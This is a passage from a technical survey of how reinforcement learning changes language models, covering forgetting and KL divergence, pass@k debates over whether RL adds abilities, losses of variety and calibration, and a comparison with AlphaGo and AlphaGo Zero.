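The KL divergence between the old and new policies measures the change in a model's behaviour more directly than the number of changed weights, which is a poor guide to it. *RL's Razor* uses this divergence to explain why RL tends to damage a model's existing abilities less than SFT does.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained some copies by SFT and others by GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Because each method's results depend on many settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and a set of older tests. For the language models, these tests covered general knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and programming. As the RL models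 improved on the new task, their scores on the older tests hardly changed. The SFT models' scores on the older tests fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

Finding out what determines the loss required many complete training runs, which would have been too expensive with language models, so the researchers used a small image classifier. It had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing, and they retrained it to classify digits as even or odd. Any digit of the same parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 2 or 8. RL rewarded all correct labels equally, while SFT trained the network on one arbitrary choice of them. The researchers then measured how much worse the network had become at recognising clothing.

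Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on the new task, where π₀ is the policy before training and π is the policy after it. In the classifier experiment, RL and SFT models fell on the same curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The relationship was weaker in the language-model experiments, where R² was 0.71. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well in the classifier experiment, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. Some networks forgot little even though their weights changed a lot, and others did the reverse.

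RL stays closer to the old policy than SFT does because it trains on the model's own answers, as in Chu and colleagues' navigation experiment. Take the three answers from the previous section, with starting probabilities of 0.70 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.05 for C, and suppose now that B and C are correct and A is wrong. The model produces B five times as often as C, so if training removes A and keeps B and C in that proportion, the new policy gives B a probability of 0.83 and C 0.17. Its KL divergence from the starting policy, KL(π ‖ π₀), is log(1/0.30), or about 1.2. SFT on a textbook that always gives C would produce an equally accurate policy with a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3.0.

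Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the policy closest to the starting point among the available policies that always answer correctly. One condition is that mixing any two available policies gives another available policy, which may not hold for a neural network. The proof also measures distance with KL(π ‖ π₀), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π). The two often rise together, and in the classifier experiment KL(π ‖ π₀) predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93.

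Unlike SFT, RL also makes wrong answers less likely, which might have mattered. To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained the chemistry model with a form of RL that reinforced correct answers and ignored wrong ones. This method behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, using wrong answers from a different model, behaved like SFT. In the classifier experiment, SFT caused less forgetting than RL when its labels were chosen to keep the KL as small as possible.

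The weight counts fit this explanation. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied SFT to correct answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced itself, about 91% of its weights stayed the same by their original measure. DPO on unfamiliar answers, without earlier SFT on the same data, left only about 7% unchanged. In a separate GRPO test, a KL penalty made almost no difference to this share (69.8% against 68.8%). Much of the contrast between RL and SFT therefore seems to come from whose answers the model learns from. *RL's Razor* tested models of moderate size, and nobody has shown that the relationship holds for the largest ones.

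### What changes inside the network

A network's activations are hard to interpret directly, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite them as combinations of a few "features" from a large set. They hope that people can recognise what each feature responds to. Features are hard to match between versions of a model if each version has its own autoencoder. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called Fixed-SAE Track, which trains a single autoencoder on activations from all the versions.

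The main model studied was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained by GRPO on mathematics for 600 steps. The reward required a correct answer inside particular formatting marks. Activations changed gradually and most strongly near the output. The largest shift in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer examined out of 28. About ten features accounted for most of the change. Among these, RL strengthened the features that responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the start of a new step in the working, and weakened those that responded to things named in the problem, units and connecting text.

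The researchers then steered the pre-RL model by adding the directions of the strengthened features to its activations as it wrote. This did not change its weights. They graded the answers both with and without the formatting requirement.

| | Correct and properly formatted | Correct in any format | Properly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
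| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of RL's gain, but in these results it does slightly better than RL, though the margins of error overlap. In either case, most of the gain is in formatting. In one example, the original model worked out the right answer, 7, but failed the strict test because it left out the formatting marks. The RL model did essentially the same arithmetic and added them. Training rewarded only answers with the marks, so it's not surprising that it strengthened layout features, and a different reward might strengthen others.

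Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the share of properly formatted answers rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. Formatting changed early, with about 86% of the total strengthening of features complete within the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly.

Du and colleagues also found a small group of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from the RL model cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features had almost no effect. But forcing the arithmetic features on in the original model produced only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that RL had gained in that comparison. These features stayed active in the RL model as it worked through a problem but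 faded in the original model.

The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so it may have missed some changes. The researchers found similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion weights, but their tests of cause and effect in those models were inconclusive.

### Preference training

Results from studies of preference training are less uniform. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, used six methods to train three models with 3 to 4 billion weights each on UltraFeedback, a public set of rated answers. They then tested how well a simple classifier could distinguish preferred from rejected answers using only the model's activations. PPO and SimPO left this about as easy as before, while GRPO and KTO made it easier. DPO made it harder in two of the three models, apparently because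 it changed the directions of features that were present both before and after training.

The finding that PPO barely changed the models' internals may not hold for RLHF in general. The researchers started with models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions, and PPO hardly changed the models' scores on a general test of conversation. The Llama model's score, for instance, went from 6.33 to 6.23 out of 10. The internals may have changed little because the training had little effect on the models' behaviour. The researchers also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, so their results might not carry over to training that adjusts every weight.

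Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, examined DPO by switching off individual parts of a network and measuring whether the preferred answer became more or less likely. Their tasks included writing film reviews with a chosen sentiment and summarising posts. They found that some parts make the preferred answer more likely and others make it less likely, and that the output depends on their combined effect. DPO rearranged these effects considerably. It could weaken the effects that worked against the preferred answer, but they sometimes remained. In a few cases, changing a single part reversed which answer the model gave.

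### Why a small change in weights can change behaviour a lot

Many tiny changes to weights can together decide an outcome when opposing effects are nearly balanced. Suppose that a token's score is the sum of 4,096 inputs, each equal to +1 or −1 and multiplied by its own weight. Changing every weight by 0.0001 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.006. If every change raises the score, it rises by 0.41, which is enough to turn an even choice between two tokens into one of 60 to 40. Training coordinates the changes in this way because the gradient gives the direction for each weight.

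The effect then builds up over the length of an answer. If a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each token, it will complete a 200-token solution correctly about 13% of the time. Cutting the chance to 0.5% raises this to about 37%. (Both examples use invented figures.)

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 additional numbers, which take up 26 bytes, to test how small a useful change could be. Each number scales a fixed pattern of changes across whole weight matrices, so adjusting one changes many weights. RLVR on GSM8K raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The researchers suggest that RL needs fewer trained numbers because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, while SFT also trains the model to store irrelevant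 details of the example answers.

The 15-point gain is probably the most flattering figure in the paper. In a table that uses baseline scores from earlier work, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before RL, which leaves much less room for improvement. That table also covers harder problems. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when RL trained 13 numbers, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights, which raised the average to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, and Llama models needed more trained numbers to improve.

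*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a related result for four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained by RL. A LoRA addition with at most 0.49% as many weights as the base model, trained on 100 problems to imitate the RL version, matched that version's accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. This is compatible with the finding that RL's changes are nearly full-rank, because an ordinary RL run can change a matrix slightly in thousands of directions even if only a few of them produce most of the improvement in accuracy.

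## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select among those already there?

Reinforcement learning (RL) reinforces answers that the model itself produces, and the previous section described cases in which a tiny addition to a base model recovered most of the benefit. Many researchers infer that RL selects among abilities the model had already learned in pre-training. Others have trained models to solve problems that the starting model failed at every recorded attempt, and they regard this as evidence of new abilities. The strength of this evidence depends largely on how many attempts the starting model gets before a problem is judged to be beyond its ability.

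### What pass@k measures

A new ability can't simply be one that the starting model had no chance of showing. A language model gives some probability to every token, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, point out, and therefore to every finite text, including every correct proof. By that standard training could never add anything. Researchers use a practical standard instead, and ask whether the model produces a correct answer within k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

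pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An answer with probability 0.02 appears at least once in 64 samples about 73% of the time. Rarer answers need far more attempts:

| Chance of success per attempt | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 | k = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 28% | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 23% | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 15% |

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage. Training can improve one while reducing the other. Suppose a model starts out solving each of ten problems 10% of the time, and after RL it solves seven of them 60% of the time and the other three never. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 42%, while its pass@64 falls from almost 100% to 70%.

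### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR on mathematics. The RL models did better at small k, but the base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its RL version at k = 128. Tests on programming and on questions about images gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

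With enough attempts, a model can hit a short numerical answer by luck, so the researchers read the working for the hardest problems each model had solved. Of 25 school problems that the base model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one sound solution. The same was true of 5 out of 6 similarly hard problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, excluding one ambiguous case. Luck matters much less in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

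They also used perplexity to check whether the RL model's solutions were improbable under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model gives the tokens of a text high probabilities on average. Under the base model, the RL model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical solutions. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves, because it covers only two problems and an average can obscure a few tokens that the model is unlikely to produce. If a model gives 96 tokens of a 100-token passage a probability of 1 and the other four a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is only about 1.1 (the minimum is 1), yet the model would write that passage on average once in 10,000 attempts.

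For contrast, the researchers tested a model of the same family that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions written by its much stronger R1. That model beat the base model at every k. So pass@k can detect an expansion of abilities, which in this comparison came from imitating a better model's text. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the RLVR methods of the time, and suggest that longer training or multi-step work with tools might give a different result.

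### Borrowing a few tokens from the RL model

If RL mostly makes the base model choose better, researchers should be able to find the choices that matter. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried to do this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then wrote a decoder, which is the procedure that picks each next token. It runs both models on the same text and, at each position, compares the base model's most likely next token with the RL model's. If the two match, the decoder samples from the base model as usual; otherwise, it uses the RL model's most likely token. It then adds the chosen token to the context for both models.

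The decoder took the RL model's token at about 4% of positions and scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). Although 4% is a small share, the answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 tokens from the RL model. Each of those tokens also influenced what the base model wrote next, and the answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

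Every answer from the combined decoder began with "Alright", the RL model's habitual opening. When the researchers made the base model start with that word, with no other help, it scored 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain. This is the clearest evidence for selection in the study, because the base model's weights produced everything after the first word. Part of such a gain may also come from presentation, as in Du and colleagues' experiment, where RL mainly taught a model to format its answers.

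The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 percentage points, but they are harder to interpret because the RL model supplied them. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. One of the RL model's more visible habits is writing "Wait" before checking a step, but when the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule, the score fell to 4.5%.

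They also tested the idea that RL only makes the base model's likely answers likelier. They sampled answers in proportion to the fourth power of the base model's probabilities, which strongly favours answers that were already likely. On MATH-500 this recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RL in three pairs of models, and on AIME it gave no consistent improvement. RL rewards correct answers, and the base model's probabilities only partly indicate which answers are correct.

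With 256 attempts per problem, the combined decoder solved 67.5%, the RL model 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. The decoder's lead over the RL model is probably not due to chance, but its lead over the base model could be. Choosing one of the two models at random to write each whole answer, in proportions that matched the decoder's pass@1, solved only 61.5%. The RL model's choices can therefore be useful without the full loss of variety that comes from sampling from that model alone.

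The decoder uses the RL model at every step, so the experiment does not show that the base model could have made those choices alone. Zhang and colleagues also say that it does not establish that RL created solutions the base model lacked. The decoder is a diagnostic tool and needs more computation than either model, so it had a computational advantage in the comparison at 256 attempts each.

### Longer training and search agents

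Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that RL can expand what a model solves if it runs for long enough. A related NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes how the company kept such a run going. It trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU-hours on roughly 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Long runs tend to stall when the policy becomes so concentrated that it gives nearly the same answer each time it samples a problem. To prevent this, NVIDIA sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and skipped problems that the model always or never solved. It also kept a small KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the penalty no longer held the policy to its starting point. Average pass@1 rose by about 15 points in mathematics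 and 55 points on the logic puzzles.

Wu and colleagues, half of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, then gave the ProRL models and their starting model up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The second version of the model solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. On one graph-colouring task, RL had raised the first version's pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both it and the starting model solved every problem. On a puzzle about counting legs, the RL model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the RL model still led at the largest number of attempts tested. Overall, prolonged RL enabled the model to solve some new problems but reduced the total number it could solve.

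These tests started from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's solutions, not from a base model. Even before reinforcement learning, then, the model could produce many good solutions, and the training could make it lose some of them.

Results from models that use tools are more favourable to the view that RL adds abilities. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, used RL to train an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, to search document collections. After three rounds of training, the model's best score in two attempts was higher than the original's best in sixteen on questions that call for a report drawn from biomedical papers. Another version was trained on a different search task, without the practice questions that the original model had failed in all sixteen attempts. It answered 37.2% of those questions correctly at least once.

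Databricks takes this as direct evidence that RL expands a model's capabilities. The result clearly shows that the model improved, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original couldn't solve those questions. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail sixteen times in a row 72% of the time. Another sixteen attempts by the original model, without any training, would then succeed at least once in 28% of such cases.

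Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used 64 attempts per question. Their hardest questions required two linked searches, such as finding who directed a film and then that person's nationality. Out of 100 such questions, the RL model solved five that the base model never did, and the base model solved one that the RL model didn't. That difference could easily be chance, since six tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, each model solved three that the other didn't. There is stronger evidence of a difference between RL and SFT on the same 200 training questions. The RL model solved nine linked-search questions that the SFT model didn't, and the reverse happened once. Zhai and colleagues call their result an expansion, but they conclude that RL shifted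 the model towards strategies it already used, mainly for combining the information it had found.

### When no sample is correct

GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when all the sampled answers fail, because every advantage is then zero, but the model may still be able to solve it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) considers a problem with a success rate of 5%, which the model will almost certainly solve at least once in 256 attempts. With the usual eight samples per problem, all eight fail about two thirds of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, they all fail over 99% of the time.

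More elaborate algorithms do not solve this. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a path-finding puzzle that the base model never solved, and the model learned nothing with any of them. All four succeeded on an easier version, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. Larger batches and longer runs do not help either, according to *POPE* (2026).

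The same thing can happen after successful SFT. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a model on 1,200 worked diagnoses of faults in AI training runs, then applied 60 steps of GRPO. The RL stage made no detectable difference on familiar kinds of fault. The model repeated most of its remaining mistakes in every sample, so GRPO had few differences between samples to learn from.

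One remedy is partial credit. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted an old computer game in which players build machines to sort robots, and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen in pre-training. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights failed all 12,800 attempts (128 at each of 100 test problems), so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

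Ordinary pass-or-fail training, which rewarded a program only if it passed every test, produced no improvement. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when hardly any programs passed every test, but the model could now occasionally write one that did. They switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved all the test problems. In related tests with simulations of bouncing balls, RL-trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar tasks and on new combinations of skills, but poorly on tasks that needed a different kind of solution.

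Another remedy is to train the model on a few solutions it did not produce itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) began each round of training by sampling up to 256 answers per problem to see which problems the model could solve. They chose ten that it rarely solved and ten slightly too hard for it, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to these, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 percentage points above the starting models across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

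The method includes imitation of a teacher, so the gain isn't due to RL alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitation can expand coverage. The average for plain RLVR also combines very different results. Plain RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did, but cut a Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

A model can also have every component skill and still fail to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found this in three small models on artificial tasks. Some versions could carry out each step reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and RL didn't improve them. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the steps, RL produced large gains.

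### Loss of variety and calibration

When several answers are equally correct, reward training tends to favour the one that was already most common. In the earlier example, the model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A is wrong, and B and C both earn a reward of 1. With no KL penalty, the average policy-gradient update to an answer's score is proportional to its probability times its advantage. B and C have the same advantage, but B is five times as common, so its score rises five times as fast. By the time these average updates have reduced A to 0.01, B has risen to about 0.97 and C has fallen from 0.05 to less than 0.02, even though C was rewarded every time the model produced it.

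The models show the same narrowing. In sixteen answers to an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, and their RL model produced 3.2. Yue and colleagues sampled the RL model at a higher temperature to restore variety. This helped a little, but the base model stayed ahead at large k. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably, though one might expect the penalty to preserve variety.

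Pass@k is a poor measure of variety because it needs only one success. A model that has forgotten four of its five methods for a problem can keep the same score, and *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) warns against treating a good score as proof that training preserved the alternatives. Researchers also disagree about whether SFT or RL narrows a model more. With one Qwen model and one set of mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues found that SFT maintained or increased coverage on six tests, while RL reduced it on four. Zhai and colleagues found the opposite for tasks involving linked searches.

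RLHF can also reduce variety by turning a mild majority preference into a strong rule. If about 73% of people prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer scores one point higher. With β = 0.1, the ideal RLHF policy multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the answer the other 27% prefer practically disappears from the output. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that RLHF models gave much less varied answers to the same prompt than SFT models did. The models it tested are now outdated, but *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) still lists diversity collapse among the problems of RL training.

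Reward training can also damage calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are right. Next-token training encourages this, since it moves probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. But suppose a model is rewarded for right answers and, given the information the model has, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and B a 30% chance. Sampling them in those proportions earns the reward 58% of the time, while always answering A earns it 70% of the time. Reward training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is no more likely to be right than before.

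The best-known measurement, now dated, comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which compared the model's probabilities with its accuracy on part of a multiple-choice exam. The average gap was under 1 percentage point for the base model and about 7 points after post-training with RLHF. The report measured token probabilities, not how confident a chatbot sounds, which developers can train directly.

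### How much of the disagreement is real

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of k. A problem that a model solves 0.1% of the time would usually count as unsolved in KARL's 16 attempts but as solved in Wu and colleagues' 16,384. The choice of tasks also contributes. Pre-training text contains a lot of mathematics, so base models already have many solutions for RL to select, whereas Sun and colleagues' puzzle language was entirely new. Of the 48 problems that the ProRL model gained, 39 were outside mathematics.

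Whether RL narrows or widens what a model can do may also depend on how long it is trained. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that RL narrows a model first and can widen it later. Early training mostly reinforces good choices that are already common. Once these are so common that the model's average reward matches theirs, a rarer, better choice becomes more likely whenever it is sampled. This works in their simplified model, but only if the rare choice earns a higher reward, and a pass-or-fail reward scores all correct answers the same. The models that Wu and colleagues tested after prolonged training had not recovered what they had lost.

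Repeated selection can also expand what a model can do. Each RL update can act only on what the model has just sampled, but it changes what the model will sample next, so a long series of updates can lead to answers that the starting model would practically never have produced. Sun and colleagues' model progressed this way from programs that passed a few tests to programs that passed them all, and AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play.

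Researchers still disagree about how far ordinary RLVR can extend a model's abilities on its own. In the studies of mathematics, it mostly made the model more reliable on problems that the starting model could already solve with many attempts. The clearest expansions of ability needed additions such as partial credit or a teacher's solutions. For someone who reads only one answer, a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 50% is as useful as a new ability, but a developer with an automatic checker could have got the same answer from the old model by sampling a few thousand times.

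Nearly all of these experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, and their results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. OpenAI's "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" reports that in October the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. No training text contained that proof, so the system as a whole went beyond what people had written down. We can't tell how much RL contributed, because OpenAI has not published how often the base model would find such a proof. If the base model would need more attempts than anyone could ever run, saying that it already had the ability would mean little.

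## How does a language model compare with AlphaGo?

Google DeepMind built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. Like a language model, it first learned by imitating people and then improved through reinforcement learning. But AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations before every move, rather than simply playing the move its trained network preferred, so its strength came partly from its weights and partly from computation during the game.

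### Imitation, self-play and a value network

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, too many for any computer to check. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used neural networks to choose which moves to examine and to judge positions without playing them out.

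AlphaGo's training began with imitation. The researchers trained a policy network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online Go server. The network learned to predict the move the human had made in each position. The calculation is the same as in next-token training, with a move in place of a token. On positions it had not seen, the network predicted 57.0% of the human moves, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. This stage took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

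The researchers then copied the network and improved the copy by policy gradient. In each game, the current network played against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, which kept it from adapting too closely to a single opponent. If z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, each move a in position s changed the weights ρ in proportion to

z × ∂log p_ρ(a | s)/∂ρ

During AlphaGo's reinforcement learning stage, a win made all of the winner's moves more likely, including the bad ones. Over 1.28 million games, good moves gained more on average than bad ones. The stage took one day and used no KL penalty. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

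The researchers trained the value network last. It predicts who will win from a given position if the reinforcement-learning network plays both sides. They first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised them because neighbouring positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

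### Searching before each move

During play, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. The current position is the root of the tree, and each branch is a possible move. For each branch, the program stores a prior probability P from the policy network, a count N of how often it has explored the move, and an average value Q of the positions it reached that way. One simulation starts at the root and repeatedly follows the move with the largest

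Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

until it reaches the edge of the tree. The program judges the position there in two ways, by asking the value network and by playing the game to its end with a much faster, cruder policy (a "rollout"). It averages the two results and uses them to update Q and N for every move along the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

The second term in the formula is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the policy network gives a high prior probability and for moves the search has rarely tried. Suppose moves A, B and C have prior probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and after 100 simulations they have 60, 30 and 10 visits and average values of −0.1, 0 and 0.4. With c = 5, AlphaGo's setting, the bonuses are about 0.57, 0.40 and 0.23. The totals are 0.47 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.63 for C, so the next simulation explores C even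 though it has the lowest prior probability.

AlphaGo's search used the imitation network as its policy network, even though the reinforcement-learning network was stronger. Silver and colleagues report that the imitation network worked better in the search, "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best move. The paper doesn't measure variety to support this explanation, but the explanation fits the narrowing that researchers later found in language models after reward training. A search benefits from several reasonable candidates, just as a user who can check many answers benefits from high pass@k.

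Reinforcement learning still contributed to AlphaGo through the value network, which learned to judge positions. The value network worked better when trained on games by the reinforcement-learning policy, which had learned from winning and losing, than on games by the imitation policy. In the program published in 2016, the reinforcement-learning policy produced the value network's training games but did not propose any moves.

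The researchers measured each part's contribution with Elo ratings, a scale on which only differences matter. A player rated d points above another should win a share of games equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry model used for reward models, with different units: one point of reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. (The AlphaGo papers print the formula with e in place of 10, but the percentages they quote, such as 79% for a gap of 230 points, fit the version with 10.)

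| Version of the 2016 program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Search without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Search without the value network | 2,416 |
| Full program, one machine | 2,890 |
| Full program, many machines | 3,140 |

The policy network alone is rated 1,373 points below the full program on one machine, so it should win about one game in 2,700 against it. This test used the imitation network, which was weaker than the reinforcement-learning network, so the table somewhat understates how well AlphaGo's trained networks could play without search.

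### AlphaGo Zero: training the network to match the search

In the 2016 program, search improved the moves, but the policy network learned nothing from it. In the version that played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the value network did learn from games that AlphaGo had played with search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which made search central to training. Earlier versions began with human games, but AlphaGo Zero began with random play and learned only by playing against itself (DeepMind, 2017).

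AlphaGo Zero has a single network that produces both move probabilities p and a value v. In every position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations guided by this network, without rollouts. It then turns the visit counts into probabilities π, and plays a move drawn from them. After the game, when the winner z is known, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

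The first term trains the value to predict the winner. The second is the next-token loss, except that the target is a set of probabilities from the search instead of a single correct move. The last term discourages large weights.

Suppose again that the network gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The search finds that C leads to better positions than expected, and the 1,600 visits end up as 200, 200 and 1,200. Dividing by 1,600 gives the network's new target:

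| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before the search | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Visits | 200 | 200 | 1,200 |
| New target | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Push on the move's score | −0.575 | −0.125 | +0.70 |

The push is the target minus the current probability, as in next-token training. In the earlier policy-gradient example, with the same starting probabilities and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the average push on C was 0.05 × 1.65, or about 0.08, because the policy rarely sampled C. The comparison is loose because those rewards were arbitrary, but it shows why search speeds up learning. The program examines C even when the network would rarely play it, then trains the network to play it much more often.

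(The targets equal the visit shares only for the first 30 moves of a game. After that, the program plays the most visited move, and the formula puts practically all the probability on it.)

The next search starts from the updated probabilities, so it can look further along promising lines and give the network a better target. Repeating this training puts the results of search into the weights. The program mixes random noise into the probabilities at the root of each search so that it can still try unlikely moves. A newly trained network must win more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far before it can generate training games.

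The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after the full three days it defeated that version by 100 games to 0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

### How much of the strength is in the weights?

Silver and colleagues also tested the larger AlphaGo Zero's network without search, by playing the move it gave the highest probability. The network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 this way, and 5,185 with the same weights and five seconds of search per move. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144 with its own search on 176 graphics processors.

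| Stronger player | Weaker player | Gap | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search (5,185) | Its network alone (3,055) | 2,130 | The network wins about 1 game in 210,000 |
| AlphaGo Fan with search (3,144) | AlphaGo Zero's network alone (3,055) | 89 | AlphaGo Fan wins about 5 games in 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search (5,185) | AlphaGo Master with search (4,858) | 327 | AlphaGo Zero wins about 87% |

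Only the last of these figures was tested directly. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, a related program that had started from human games, by 89 games to 11 in a match with longer thinking times. The first figure is an extrapolation, since nobody played hundreds of thousands of games. Ratings based largely on games between programs can also be too high.

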